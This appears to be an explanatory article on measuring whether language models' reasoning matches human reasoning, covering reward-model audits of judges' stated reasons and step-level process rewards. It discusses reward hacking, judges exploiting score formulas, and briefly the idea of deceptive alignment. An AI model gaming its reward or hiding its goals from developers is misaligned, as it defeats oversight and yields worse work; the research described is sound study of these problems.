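# Evaluating whether language models' reasoning and training data align with human reasoning

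## What it means for a model's reasoning to align with human reasoning

Process-level alignment is agreement between a language model and people in how they reach a conclusion, as well as in the conclusion itself. A model may give the right answer, or the answer people prefer, through reasoning that no person would use or endorse, and someone who sees only the answer cannot detect this. Researchers in machine learning and cognitive science therefore look for evidence about the process: what a model writes before answering, which problems take it more effort, what mistakes it makes, what happens inside the network, and what kinds of human reasoning its training text contained.

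### How language models learn to write out reasoning

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). During pretraining, developers run the network on an enormous body of text and adjust its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, observe that people understand this objective well because they wrote it down. The procedures the network learns are less well understood, since nobody specified them.

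Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers usually train it further on examples of good responses and then with rewards. In reward training, the model writes a response, a scoring rule assigns the response a number, and the training procedure changes the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Many current systems are reasoning models, which learn at this stage to write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, between the question and the answer. Writing the trace can improve the answer considerably, but Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) caution in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* that it does not necessarily describe the computation that produced the answer. The extent to which it does is called its faithfulness, which researchers test in separate experiments.

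An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. If a model adds 147 and 291 and makes two mistakes that cancel out, it still arrives at 438 and gets the same reward as it would for flawless work. A process reward model scores each step of the trace, so it could penalise both mistakes.

A preference reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people marked the one they liked better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes this as the most common kind of reward model. It usually rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

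P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a 50% probability that people prefer A, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. According to the accompanying *Lecture 8*, this single score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's psychology and culture. The score doesn't show why annotators preferred A, so a reward model can predict their choices for reasons they would reject. Some researchers therefore also collect the annotators' reasons and measure rationale consistency, the share of those reasons that appear in a model's stated reasons.

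### Equal answers from unequal procedures

Two solvers can reach the same answer by different reasoning. To add 147 and 291, a schoolchild starts from the right. The ones add up to 8. The tens add up to 13, so the child writes 3 and carries 1. The hundreds, with the carried 1, add up to 4, giving 438. Another solver writes the digits from left to right, looking one column ahead to guess each carry. The hundreds add up to 3, but the tens add up to more than 9, so this solver writes 4, then 3, then 8.

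The two procedures give different answers for 147 + 255. The tens add up to exactly 9, so whether anything carries into the hundreds depends on the units, two columns away. The schoolchild gets 402, but the solver who looks only one column ahead sees a 9, expects no carry and gets 302. A test without sums of this kind would give both procedures the same score.

Language models write numbers from left to right, whereas the school method for addition works from right to left. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence from three models that they rely on a simple left-to-right heuristic when adding. The heuristic has high though imperfect accuracy with two numbers, but it breaks down as more numbers are added.

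Other researchers have looked inside networks for the procedure. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), the model GPT-J represents each number as a point on a helix, which has a straight part that grows with the number and circular parts that repeat like the hands of a clock. Components in the middle of the network combine the two numbers' helices into the helix of the sum, and later components turn that into the digits of an answer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) instead describes largely separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. The researchers test this by transplanting the activity of one digit's circuit from another sum and checking whether only that digit of the answer changes. The digit-by-digit account is closer to school arithmetic than the helix account, but the two can't be told apart from the model's answers alone.

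Cognitive scientists faced this difficulty long before language models existed, and in 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr gave them a vocabulary for it. He proposed that any information-processing system can be studied at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate a solution. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's own example, which Ku and colleagues retell, was a cash register. The laws of arithmetic explain what it computes, including why the order of the shopping does not affect the total, but not how the machine computes it. For 147 + 291, the sum belongs to the computational level, carrying and helices to the algorithmic level, and brain cells or network weights to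 the implementation level. Process-level alignment is mainly a question about the algorithmic level.

Psychologists who study people face the same gap between levels. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that neural networks now show much of the behaviour that had served as evidence for symbolic procedures in the human mind. If a network without built-in symbols behaves in the same way, the behaviour is weaker evidence that people use such procedures.

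The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence, explained in Dawson's *Mind Body World* (2013), fits this question best. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, giving the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and run it on the same architecture, meaning the same basic operations, whatever they are physically made of. Dawson uses ELIZA, a 1960s program that slotted fragments of a user's sentences into ready-made templates, to show how little weak equivalence proves. ELIZA had no grasp of language, yet some users were very hard to convince that it was not human. The Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person, can at best establish weak equivalence.

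Dawson argues that behaviour can provide evidence about which procedure a system uses, because procedures have side effects. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues roughly the opposite, that behaviour can never settle the question because if one algorithm computes a function then indefinitely many do, and they all give the same outputs. Suppose one person stores the distances between the cities of Alberta as a table and another stores them as a map. Both can answer every question about distance and direction, but the person with the table will quickly say that Edmonton is 439 kilometres from Fort McMurray and will be slow to say in which direction it lies, while the person with the map will show the reverse pattern. Dawson names three sources of such evidence, which are the intermediate steps, the relative difficulty of different problems, and the errors. Correspondingly, researchers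 studying language models compare reasoning traces with think-aloud protocols (records of what people say while they solve a problem), trace length with human response times, and model errors with human ones.

Strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's full sense is an implausible goal for a language model, whose basic operations are multiplications of large arrays of numbers. In practice, researchers test how closely a model's reasoning matches human reasoning, and the match can differ from one part of a task to another. In an experiment by Guiomar and colleagues, a player presses buttons that light up red or green. Three of the four buttons show red half the time, and one shows red 90% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player must name the odd one out. People succeeded in about 61% of games, against 67.8% for the best possible strategy, and the model GPT-5 mini did about as well as people.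 The researchers then measured how much of each player's shortfall came from pressing uninformative buttons and how much came from drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. Every model chose its evidence less well than people did, but several reasoning models drew conclusions as well as people or better, so GPT-5 mini's human-level overall score reflected a different mix of strengths.

### Three targets

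"Reasoning like a human" can mean at least three things. It can mean reasoning as people actually do, including their mistakes (the descriptive target). It can mean reasoning as people think they should, whether by the rules of logic and probability or by the standards of a profession (the normative target). It can also mean reasoning in a way that a person can follow and verify, even if no person would have reasoned that way (the checkable target). For example, a formal proof of ten thousand tiny steps may meet the checkable target even though it looks nothing like how a mathematician thinks.

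Decades of experiments show that people do not reason as they believe they should, so the descriptive and normative targets differ. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) cites the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, in which people often fail to apply an abstract if-then rule but succeed with a logically equivalent rule about a familiar social situation. People are also more likely to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, which most would admit on reflection is a mistake.

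A model can meet one target and miss another. Ku and colleagues describe tests of whether GPT-4's probability judgements are coherent, such as whether the probabilities it gives for an event happening and not happening add up to 1. Its answers systematically violated the rules of probability in a pattern that resembles the human one, so it partly met the descriptive target but missed the normative one. Models that write out their reasoning before choosing between gambles show the opposite result. They almost always pick the option with the highest expected value, which people do not. When asked to predict what people would choose, the models also greatly overestimated how rational people are.

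When the goal is reasoning that people can check, failures can be harder to notice. Li and colleagues applied a taxonomy of 28 cognitive elements to 192,000 model traces and 1,346 records of people thinking aloud. When people were on the way to a wrong answer, their reasoning became incoherent and they commented more on their own uncertainty. Model traces that led to wrong answers stayed highly coherent. A reader who relies on the usual signs of confusion can therefore miss a model's error even when the text is easy to follow.

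The largest set of data on the gap between the descriptive and normative targets covers people's choices and includes no reasoning traces. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with "aligned" versions from the same developer, where "aligned" means only that a model was trained on examples and preferences after pretraining. The researchers gave each model the history of a game up to a point where a person had to decide, then recorded the probability it assigned to each option. The 10,050 decisions came from bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. Base models predicted the human choices better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Aligned models predicted better in games that people played only once, by 57 comparisons to 14, and in choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28.

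Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversal to what annotators reward. People bluff and retaliate over many rounds but disapprove of such conduct when they rate a chatbot, so preference training makes the model less likely to predict it. This fits the finding that aligned models also did better in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, when there was nothing yet to retaliate for. But the explanation conflates two senses of "normative". In the one-shot games, the researchers compared the models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and the aligned models came closer to it (a mean correlation of 0.41, against 0.28 for base models). The equilibrium in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is to betray the other player, whereas annotators are said to favour cooperation and fairness, so anyone who adopts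 the normative target has to specify whose norms they mean.

### Whether human reasoning is the right standard

People have several reasons to want a model to reason as humans do, and the reasons do not all support the same target.

One reason to want a model to reason like a person is that its errors would be easier to predict. Users know roughly how other people go wrong and can guard against it, but machine errors can be much stranger. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29. Nobody would expect that gap from watching people count. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its successors may well count such lists correctly, but the example shows how a non-human procedure can surprise its users. Another reason is that a supervisor who can follow the steps can catch a bad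 one before acting on the answer, which requires only the checkable target.

The argument from generalisation is more contested. Li and colleagues note that models master hard skills and then fail on simple variants, as when the addition heuristic fails with more numbers to add. They infer that models reach correct outputs by mechanisms fundamentally unlike those that let young children use new concepts in unfamiliar settings. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* offers a different kind of evidence, from a test in which a model must defend and revise its position through thesis, antithesis and synthesis. Under this test, GPT-5-chat loses more than 40 points out of 100 on GSM, a set of school mathematics problems. It is unclear what the loss measures, since few people solve school mathematics problems by dialectic, and a model that gives way when challenged may have solved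 the problem soundly at first. The general argument also has a gap. Generalisation requires a procedure that is correct over a wide range of inputs, but that procedure need not be a human one. A pocket calculator, for example, adds correctly for every input it can hold, though it does not carry digits as a child does.

Two further uses depend on how people actually reason. Psychologists who want a model of the mind, and social scientists who want simulated participants, need a model that reproduces people's errors as well as their successes. A teacher needs a worked solution that the pupil could carry out, so an explanation in terms of helices is useless even if it is accurate. A good tutor also needs to recognise the mistakes that pupils typically make.

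One objection to all this is that human reasoning is often poor. Wason's subjects failed at elementary logic, and the players in the button game fell short of the best strategy by about seven percentage points. Models now outperform most people on hard mathematics. A revised version of the paper by Li and colleagues lists a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which it attributes to OpenAI, among the skills that models have mastered. Training such a system to think like an average person would make it worse. And for someone who wants only correct outputs, using the same procedure as humans is just one of many ways to get them.

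The objection is a good one against the descriptive target as a general aim. It has much less force against the checkable target, because a proof that almost nobody could produce is one that somebody should be able to verify. The choice of target should depend on the use. A researcher simulating negotiations should want the model to bluff as people do. A hospital should want diagnostic reasoning that meets medical standards and that a doctor can check, without the oversights a tired doctor would make.

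That reply leaves a practical difficulty, because developers tend to build one model for all these purposes. Shapira and colleagues argue that a developer cannot preserve the full spread of human behaviour while optimising a model against a single reward model built from annotators' preferences. If they are right, some of the conflict between targets comes from current training methods, and users may need a different model for each purpose.

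### The human ceiling

People also disagree with one another, so a model can rarely agree perfectly with "human reasoning." The level of agreement between one group of people and another, called the human ceiling, limits how much agreement to expect from a model.

The lottery data that Shapira and colleagues used contain 28 to 31 people per problem, which is enough for an illustration with otherwise invented numbers. Suppose 30 people face each of many lotteries, and a researcher splits them at random into two groups of 15. If 70% of the whole population would take the first gamble, the share in a group of 15 will stray from 70% by chance, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 15), or about 12 percentage points. Suppose also that the population's share varies from lottery to lottery with a standard deviation of 20 points. If chance variation is about the same for every lottery, the expected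 correlation between the two groups is the true variance divided by the total variance:

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.014) ≈ 0.74.

If the choices of two groups of fifteen people correlate at 0.74, a model whose predictions correlate at 0.70 with one group's choices matches that group nearly as well as another fifteen people would. The model's 0.70 looks mediocre when compared with a perfect correlation of 1.

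The ceiling is a reference point that a model can exceed. A model that gave the population's exact shares would have no sampling noise of its own and would reach about 0.86, the square root of 0.74. The ceiling also rises with group size, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many people it is based on. It applies chiefly to the descriptive target, because a model can get a point of logic right even when people disagree about it.

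### Training-data support

If a model reasons in a human way, a natural explanation is that it learnt to do so from human text. This connection is called training-data support, and it has two parts. Presence is how much the training data contain a given kind of reasoning. Dependence is how much the model's output relies on those data, so that the output would change if the documents containing that reasoning had less weight in training.

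Searching the training text can show that it contains a kind of reasoning, but showing that a model's output depends on that reasoning requires an experiment or an estimate. Explanations of how to carry a digit are surely common on the web, yet if the helix account of GPT-J is correct, the network adds by another method. Output can also depend on documents that contain no relevant reasoning. Ku and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 counted to 30 so much better than to 29 because 30 is more frequent in ordinary text, and most of its occurrences there presumably have nothing to do with counting letters. They report the same pattern for a simple cipher, where GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Neither test altered the training data, so the dependence is an inference from the pattern of errors.

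## Audits of reward models: right verdicts and the reasons behind them

Most preference datasets record only which of two responses an annotator preferred. When annotators also write down their reasons, researchers can check whether a reward model that matches their verdicts also matches their reasons.

### What a preference label leaves out

To fit the scores r in the Bradley-Terry formula, developers minimise the average of this loss over many labelled pairs, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns a lead in score into a probability:

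loss = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score equally and 0.05 when the preferred response scores three points higher. The formula doesn't include the annotator's reason for preferring that response. Suppose that in every training pair the better response is both more accurate and longer. A model that scores accuracy and a model that scores length can then reach the same loss, and their scores diverge only when they are given a long, inaccurate response.

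Benchmarks grade the finished model by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks as people did:

accuracy = (pairs in which the model's choice matches the label) / (all pairs).

This discards still more, since a lead of 0.01 counts for as much as a lead of 5.

A generative reward model writes an assessment in words before it chooses, so a reader can at least see its stated reasons. Developers usually train such a judge with an outcome reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, write out what follows. The expected reward adds up the probability of every assessment that ends in the right verdict:

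expected reward = Σ P(reasons, right verdict) = P(right verdict).

The reward depends only on how often a judge's verdicts are right, so two equally accurate judges earn the same reward even if one checks facts and the other counts bullet points.

The same holds for any outcome reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) notes that such a reward treats a scientific answer the same whether the model derived it or found it by guessing candidates and checking them. But a correct verdict is especially easy to reach by bad reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out that a mathematics problem has a great many possible answers, so a model seldom reaches the right one by chance. A judge that picks between two responses would be right half the time by guessing at random.

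GRPO, a popular training method, makes this problem worse. It samples several judgements of the same pair and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every judgement in a group reaches the right verdict, they all score 1, so none is above average and careful judgements get no more reinforcement than careless ones.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

In February 2026, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba and university colleagues published *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of judges' reasons. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators compared pairs of responses and explained their choices, and took 250 comparisons each from general conversation, code, science and technology, and multilingual tasks. They had GPT-5 split the annotators' explanations into atomic reasons, each making one specific point.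 They told it to merge duplicates, drop vague remarks and conflicting statements, and keep only points that identified a problem with a response. The researchers inspected 93 of the results by hand and kept comparisons with three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.37.

Each judge had to list its own reasons in order of importance and then give a verdict. A procedure called MetaJudge compares the two lists. A language model rates from 0 to 1 how fully a judge's reason makes a given human point, with 0 for a remark too general to locate the problem. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason, so a single broad remark cannot take credit for several. MetaJudge chooses the pairing with the highest total, S, and then

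rationale consistency = average over all comparisons of (S / number of human reasons).

One of the study's examples concerns a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and a "count limit 100". Response A offered four slogans with hashtags. Response B offered three labelled options with emoji. The annotators preferred B, and their explanations yielded four reasons:

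- Response A never names the product, and B does.
- Response A uses hashtags, which do not suit an advertisement.
- Response A goes over 100 characters, and B stays under.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, both chose B, so pairwise accuracy rates their judgements equally. o3-mini's reasons included B's emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which states that the advertisements are under 100 characters. It did not check the length or identify the missing product name, and it scored 0 because it recovered none of the four reasons. o3 listed the length, the missing product name and the missing idea of playing in advance, but not the hashtags, so it scored 3/4, or 75%.

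Wang and colleagues tested 19 models in this way. Accuracy and rationale consistency generally rose together, but the best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4. Models from the same developer can have similar accuracy but differ greatly in their stated reasons. For example, o3 and o3-mini had similar overall accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap. These models now have successors, so the figures are a poor guide to how good the best current judges are.

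The ranking seems fairly stable. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced a Qwen model as the matcher, the two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.983). The team also collected 207 comparisons of creative writing from a different group of annotators, and the models ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.85).

### Training a judge on its reasons

Wang and colleagues then used the annotators' reasons as a training signal. For this they replaced simple recall with average precision, which gives more credit for matched reasons near the top of the list. For each rank k that holds a matched reason, one takes the share of the first k reasons that match, adds these shares up and divides by the number of human reasons. Suppose a judge matches three of four human reasons, at ranks 1, 3 and 4. The shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, so

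average precision = (1 + 0.667 + 0.75) / 4 ≈ 0.60.

The same three matches at ranks 1, 2 and 3 would give 0.75. The training reward multiplies this number by the outcome reward:

reward = average precision × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong).

The judgement in the example earns 0.60 if its verdict is right and nothing if it is wrong. A right verdict with no matched reasons also earns nothing, so o3-mini's judgement of the advertisements would have earned nothing.

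The team trained two Qwen3 models with this reward and, for comparison, with the outcome reward alone. With this reward, the models agreed better with people's reasons and also gave better verdicts. The larger model scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect subtle differences without being misled by style, compared with 84.9% for the outcome reward. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning comparisons, it scored 82.0% compared with 75.7%. The smaller model gained 3.1 points on RM-Bench and 9.1 on JudgeBench.

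The effect on rationale consistency was more mixed:

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Outcome reward only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Outcome and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The often-quoted rise from 25% to 37% compares the trained judge with the starting model. The gap between the trained judge and the outcome-only judge is wider. But the reasons used for training also came from HelpSteer3. On creative writing, with new annotators, the trained judge was only 1.4 points better than the starting model. Its benefit there came mostly from avoiding the decline that outcome-only training caused.

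That decline is perhaps the study's most informative result. Both judges earned nearly identical outcome rewards during training, yet the outcome-only judge's reasons got steadily worse, moving from specific evidence, such as the location of an error, to remarks such as that one response is more detailed. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward included reasons, that share fell to 0.05%.

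The researchers also trained a model with each judge and tested the resulting models on Arena Hard v2, a collection of demanding user requests. On creative writing, the model trained with the reason-based judge scored 69.1%, against 62.0% for the one trained with the outcome-only judge. On the hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, but the confidence intervals overlap, so that difference could be noise.

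### How much the consistency score can show

The audit covers how a judge explains its preference between two finished responses, not the reasoning of the model that wrote them. Process reward models, which score a solver's individual steps, address that reasoning more directly.

A judge's stated reasons may not explain its own verdict either, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge of their similar work. A model could learn what annotators tend to write and produce it alongside a verdict it reached in some other way. Sun and colleagues partly tested this by editing one response in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important point changed. One judge, built on Llama, updated its assessment of that point in 64.5% of cases before they trained it on the quality of its reasons and in 88.9% afterwards. Its reasons did respond to the evidence, but the test doesn't show whether its verdict depended on those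 reasons.

The annotators' reasons may also be unreliable. Annotators may choose on impression and compose their reasons afterwards, and people's reports on their own reasons have well-known limits. The reasons can also rest on a debatable reading of the task. In the advertising example, the request did not say whether its limit of 100 meant characters or words, and the annotators counted characters. Response A has about 65 words, so a judge that counted words would have found no fault with its length and would have lost a point for a defensible interpretation.

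Wang and colleagues conclude from the best scores, near 0.4, that models have much room to improve. The largest gap is that they do not report how many of these reasons another person would recover. The lists combine comments from several annotators. If three annotators had each contributed two of the four reasons on a list, any one of them would score only 0.5 against it, and a newcomer would probably score less. A judge limited to five reasons also cannot score 1 when the list has six or seven. It is therefore unclear whether 0.4 is poor or close to what a careful person would achieve.

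The matcher is also a model. Two matchers agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they apply the instructions alike but not that people would accept the same matches. Still, every judge faced the same lists and the same matcher, so comparisons between judges, including those before and after training, are much more reliable than the absolute scores.

Wang and colleagues call the combination of right verdicts and wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". They borrow the term from Evan Hubinger and others, who used it in 2019 for a more specific and more alarming case, a model that pursues its own goals and behaves well in training so that its developers will not change those goals. The Qwen experiments give no evidence on whether o3-mini has such goals. "Shortcut learning" would be a better name for what o3-mini did, because it relied on surface cues.

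### Over-optimisation and the model that learns from the judge

A reward model matters mainly for its effect on the model trained with it, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the score equals the true quality of an answer plus a bonus for bullet points. A change that adds three points of bonus and removes one point of quality raises the score by two, so training reinforces it. The reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. A fixed benchmark can easily miss the weakness because its responses do not come from a model trained over thousands of attempts to raise that score.

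In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train the same smaller model. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but performance on independent tests collapsed with RRM-32B as the judge, while it kept improving with Qwen3-14B.

The two judges differed much more in their reasons. Lai and colleagues measure "spurious correctness", the share of right verdicts whose reasons miss the decisive point. In their illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the judge rightly prefers the sympathetic reply but explains that it has a bulleted list. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's spurious share was 59.0%, against 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Their combined score counts only right verdicts with acceptable reasons, so for RRM-32B it is

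0.747 × (1 − 0.590) ≈ 0.306,

or 30.6%, although its accuracy is 74.7%. Across the judges they tested, this combined score on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.947 with the performance of the models trained by those judges. Plain accuracy had a correlation of 0.366. The correlations rest on a handful of judges, most of them variants of two Qwen models, so they are suggestive at best.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence, because it starts from the same models and changes only the reward. R-Align gives a judge a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and a second model finds that its reasons capture the core of a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, outcome-only training raised the spurious share on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%, while R-Align lowered it to 29.2%. Lai and colleagues then used the judges to train an 8-billion-parameter model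 and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. The average was 59.1 with the untrained 14-billion judge, 59.4 with the outcome-only judge and 61.7 with the R-Align judge. With the 8-billion judges, the averages were 58.1, 57.6 and 59.7. Outcome-only training therefore made the judges more accurate but hardly changed the scores of the models trained with them. The gains from R-Align were uneven, and with the smaller judge the score on one instruction-following test fell.

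R-Align offers much weaker evidence about human reasoning, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, it combined the comments of several annotators. For the other two benchmarks, it was given only the label and had to explain after the fact why the preferred response was better. Gemini 3 Pro was also the matcher on the benchmarks, and it gave its own judgements the lowest spurious shares of any model, between 1.6% and 5.6%. In a check on 53 cases, its matching decisions agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). This supports its use as a matcher but does not show that its explanations match people's actual reasons.

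Sun and colleagues object to matching a judge's reasons against a reference, because the judge may have a sound reason that the reference lacks, or may repeat the reference's point without evidence for it. Their method, DeCert, scores whether the judge's stated claims hold up, whether they cover the issues that matter, and whether they support the verdict. It takes the geometric mean of the three scores, so high scores on two cannot make up for a very low score on the third. It then trains the judge to prefer better-argued judgements, even when all the candidates reach the right verdict. Of the three targets, Wang and colleagues aim at the descriptive one, while DeCert is closer to the checkable one.

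On RM-Bench, a Qwen3 judge with 8 billion parameters scored 76.2% when trained with DeCert, against 73.5% with outcome-only training on the same data. Sun and colleagues also tested the R-Align judge of the same size, which scored 72.8%. R-Align used different training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of its reward. The result is consistent, however, with Lai and colleagues' own finding that R-Align barely improved the accuracy of a judge this size on HelpSteer3 (73.1%, against 72.9% with outcome-only training). R-Align's advantage appears mostly in the models trained using the judge.

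### Rewards for the reasoning trace in preference tasks

These methods all train the judge. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the reasoning trace of the model that answers the user. The method scores the trace as a whole because open-ended requests rarely have a single correct sequence of steps.

For each pair of responses in the training data, GPT-4o infers a checklist of considerations that make the preferred response better, such as the user's intent or a constraint. During training, another model rates how well a trace addresses each item on a scale from 2 to 10, where 6 is adequate. The checklist score is 0 if the average rating is 6 or less and 1 if the average is 10.

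Good traces tend to go with good answers, so adding this score directly would partly reward the same thing twice. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running estimate, α, of the usual ratio between the checklist score and the reward for the answer. The trace earns a bonus only for what exceeds that estimate:

bonus = 0.05 × max(0, checklist score − α × answer reward).

If the items average 8, the checklist score is 0.5. With an answer reward of 0.6 and α at 0.5, the expected part is 0.3, the surplus is 0.2 and the bonus is 0.01. Training compares several responses to the same request, so even a bonus this small can change the order of responses whose answers score almost the same.

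The researchers trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, with and without the bonus. GPT-4.1 then compared their answers on three sets of 80 to 200 requests. The models trained with the bonus won more often than they lost, by 7.67 to 10.92 percentage points on average. A version that didn't subtract the expected part lost to the full method on all five models. The traces seem to have become longer during training, while the final answers stayed about the same length.

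These results show that rewarding the trace can improve answers, at least as judged by another model, but not that the traces became more like human reasoning. GPT-4o had to guess the considerations behind each preference, and some of the preferences came from GPT-4. A trace can also mention every item on a checklist without the answer depending on any of them.

### When a process measure becomes the target

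A score for reasons is a proxy too, and a model can learn to satisfy it in unintended ways. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons alone, the judge learnt to list reasons that matched the annotators' and then give a verdict that contradicted those reasons. Multiplying the reasons score by the outcome reward prevents this failure. *EnGRICH* also gives credit for reasons only when the verdict is right, but it adds the credit to the outcome reward, so a right verdict with poor reasons still earns a higher reward than a wrong verdict.

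Another weakness of the multiplied reward's formula is that a judge can raise its score by adding guesses to its list of reasons. Average precision does not fall when a judge adds unmatched reasons at the end of the list, and Wang and colleagues did not fix the list's length in training. In the earlier example, a judge scoring 0.60 could add fifteen false reasons and then happen to match the fourth human reason at rank 20, which would add (4/20)/4 = 0.05 to its score. The study does not report that its judges did this, and the trained judge's reasons became more specific. The EnGRICH reward discourages some guessing because it penalises a judge more for getting a key point wrong than for omitting it.

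Errors in matching matter more when training depends on the matching. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which also tries to use human critiques in this way, reports that similarity to those critiques was an accurate signal only 85.71% of the time. The paper attributes both weaker judges and unstable training to the errors.

Making the judge reason more may delay over-optimisation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained by judges without a reasoning trace severely hacked their reward. Models trained by reasoning judges also reached almost the highest possible reward, but a separate "gold-standard" judge gave their answers increasingly high ratings. That judge was another language model, so its ratings could mean that the answers improved or that they became better at scoring well with language models.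 Human approval is ambiguous in the same way, because preference training can make wrong answers more convincing to people.

For this reason, a rise in the measure used for training is weak evidence that reasoning has improved, and a different measure is more informative. DeCert's training used no human reasons, so its judge cannot have improved by learning to match the annotators' lists of reasons, yet its average precision against those reasons rose from 0.206 to 0.262. That gain is smaller than the Qwen team's twelve-point gain in rationale consistency on HelpSteer3, though the two scores are not directly comparable.

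## Scores for individual reasoning steps

A process reward model gives a score to each step of a solution such as this one, which reduces 16/64 to its lowest terms:

1. We have to write 16/64 in its lowest terms.
2. There is a 6 in the top number and a 6 in the bottom one, so we can cross them out.
3. That leaves 1/4.
4. No number above 1 divides both 1 and 4, so the answer is 1/4.

The answer is right, so the solution earns an outcome reward of 1. But step 2 is invalid. Cancelling the 2s in 12/24 the same way also gives 1/4, but 12/24 equals 1/2.

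### Human and automatic labels

Researchers trained early process reward models on human labels for each step. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) compared these models with outcome reward models as verifiers, which pick the best of many candidate solutions. Lightman and colleagues also produced the dataset PRM800K, which holds about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 GPT-4 solutions to competition problems, according to *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024). People marked each step as positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but no progress) or negative (incorrect). In the solution above, they would presumably mark step 1 neutral and step 2 negative.

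Human labels are expensive, so the makers of a dataset called Math-Shepherd replaced them with an estimate. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and

label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / (all continuations).

This measures the chance of success from that point, which can differ from the soundness of the step. Step 2 is invalid, but a model continuing from it only has to write down what is left, so perhaps 7 of 8 continuations reach 1/4 and the step gets a label of 0.88. A sound first step towards a difficult proof gets a label near 0 if the model that writes the continuations can't finish the proof. The same step would get a higher label if a stronger model wrote them.

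Xia and colleagues compared two scorers built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, one trained on PRM800K, which has human labels, and the other on Math-Shepherd. All the test solutions had right answers, but about half contained an invalid step. The PRM800K scorer got a macro F1 score of 68.6 at locating the error and the Math-Shepherd scorer got 60.0, where guessing gives roughly 50. PRM800K's scorer did better even though Math-Shepherd has about six times as many labelled solutions. The datasets also contain different problems, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. On school problems of a kind that Math-Shepherd covers, the Math-Shepherd scorer was the best at deciding whether a solution contained an error.

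Researchers rank whole solutions by combining their step scores, usually by taking the product or the minimum. If errors are independent, the product is the probability that every step is right. The product falls as solutions get longer. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each have a product of 0.60 but a minimum of 0.95. The minimum rates a solution by its worst step, and Xia and colleagues found that it identified flawed solutions better than either the arithmetic or the geometric mean.

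### How well scorers find errors

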